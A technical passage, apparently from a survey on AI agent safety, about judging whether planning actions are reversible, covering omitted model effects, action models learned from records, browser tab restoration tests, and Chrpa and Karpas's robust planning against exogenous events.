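Suppose a truck crosses from A to B on an old bridge that collapses behind it. If the modeller forgets that driving deletes the fact "bridge stands", a checker finds the reverse plan "drive back" and classifies the drive as reversible. The proof is correct for the model, but the real truck is stranded. If the modeller includes the collapse but leaves out a ferry that would take the truck back to A, the checker classifies the drive as irreversible, although the truck can return.

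| Left out of the model | Example | Possible false verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that the action deletes | The bridge collapses behind the truck | Reversible |
| A fact that the action adds | The truck sets off a speed camera | Reversible |
| A precondition of the way back | The return trip needs a permit | Reversible |
| A whole action | A ferry runs from B to A | Irreversible |
| An effect of the way back | The ferry crew refills the tank | Irreversible |

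Wrongly judging an action reversible is the more dangerous error, because the truck may be lost, whereas wrongly judging it irreversible only means asking a person an unnecessary question. The dangerous error comes from a model that omits effects of the action or preconditions of the actions that would undo it. Omitting an entire action can only remove ways back, so it does not cause this error. For a safety check, it is therefore better to describe a few recovery actions completely than many roughly.

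A program can also learn the model from records of past actions, in a way that errs toward calling actions irreversible. Juba, Le and Stern described such a method in 2021. Roughly, it assumes that an action needs every fact that was true each time someone used it, and it takes the observed changes as the action's effects. If every recorded drive from B to A took place in daylight, the learned model requires daylight. As long as the records include all the relevant facts and the actions behave as STRIPS assumes, any plan that works in the learned model, including a reverse plan, also works in reality. A verdict of "irreversible" proves little, because the model may well require conditions that the action doesn't need, such as daylight for the drive.

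The condition about relevant facts is the weak point. *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience* (2021) covers cases where a planner cannot find a correct solution because it lacks the necessary concepts, and argues that there will always be attributes for which automated planners cannot plan. Neither a proof nor more records of the same kind can reveal a fact that the model cannot represent.

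Even a familiar action's reversibility may depend on such a fact. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web pages, closed the tab without saving and reopened it with the browser's command. Text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Someone who had tried only a plain text box in Firefox could reasonably have written "reopen tab" as the inverse of "close tab".

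### Other actors

The definition of a reversible action assumes that nothing else happens between the action and the undo. Lukáš Chrpa and Erez Karpas have studied tasks where this assumption is false, under the name "planning against nature". These tasks include events as well as the agent's actions. Events have preconditions and effects, as actions do, but the agent does not choose when they occur, and any number of them may occur between two actions.

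Chrpa and Karpas (2024), in *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events*, define a plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ as robust if nature cannot spoil it. Let *S*₀ contain every state that events can produce from the initial state, including the initial state itself. Let *S*ᵢ contain every state that events can produce after the agent applies *a*ᵢ in some state of *S*ᵢ₋₁. The plan is robust if

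- the preconditions of each *a*ᵢ hold in all states of *S*ᵢ₋₁, and
- the goal holds in all states of *S*ₙ.

One of their examples is a robot with two hands that carries objects between rooms. If it holds a fragile object in one hand and anything in the other, the fragile object may crack. In a model without events, the robot can undo picking up a second object by putting it down. With events, *S*₀ after the second pick-up contains a state in which the fragile object has already cracked, and no action repairs it. Picking up the second object therefore has a reverse plan but no robust one.

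Deciding whether a given plan is robust is PSPACE-complete. Chrpa and Karpas translate the question into an ordinary planning task in which the planner chooses the events and tries to make some precondition or the goal false. If this task is unsolvable, the plan is robust, so the unsolvability detectors described earlier could also help confirm that an undo plan is robust.

Robustness is a strict standard. If a truck has driven from A to B and the road back sometimes closes and later reopens, "drive back" is not robust because the road may be closed at that moment. In *On Verifying Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature*, Chrpa and Karpas therefore let each action wait for a condition, here "the road is open". They extend the fairness assumption from FOND planning to events, so the road must eventually reopen. The truck is then certain to return, but it may have to wait for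 any length of time, so harm done before the undo is again a problem. A year later, in *On Generating Robust Plans and Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature*, Chrpa and Karpas (2025) presented a method for finding such strategies using facts that events will eventually make true again.

Waiting does not help if an event is permanent, such as a landslide that destroys the road. Chrpa and Karpas's paper on waiting describes an earlier technique that identifies events that may be irreversible and lead to dead ends. The agent must either avoid making such an event possible or remove the possibility before the event can occur. Here reversibility analysis applies to natural events, and the agent's actions are checked for which of those events they allow.

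The first method for finding robust plans applied the delete relaxation to events, which overstated what nature can do. A ship, for example, never ran out of fuel. Any plan the method accepted was robust, but it could miss others. *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2026) compared it with exact methods. In 12 tasks with ships on limited fuel or dogs on leashes, the first method always reported that no robust plan existed, although nine of the tasks had one. The exact methods were right on all 12. The faster of them needed up to about three minutes per task, while the first method took less than a third of a second. In an undo check, the first method would err on the side of caution, reporting some safe ways back as missing. The tasks are small and artificial, and in all of them the planner is given every event in advance.

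Listing events does not answer the objection from shared work, because robustness concerns only whether other actors can disrupt the agent. In Waghmare and Sufi's database test, the colleague's row did not prevent the agent from dropping its table, so the undo would count as robust even though it destroyed the row.

Weld and Etzioni's conditions would not protect the row either, because they cover only what was true when the agent received its instruction, and the row did not exist then. Weld and Etzioni could leave such a case aside because they assumed that the agent is the only cause of change, an assumption they said later work would have to weaken. Handling this case requires a different definition of undoing rather than a more detailed model, because the recovery tests showed that the earlier state is the wrong target.
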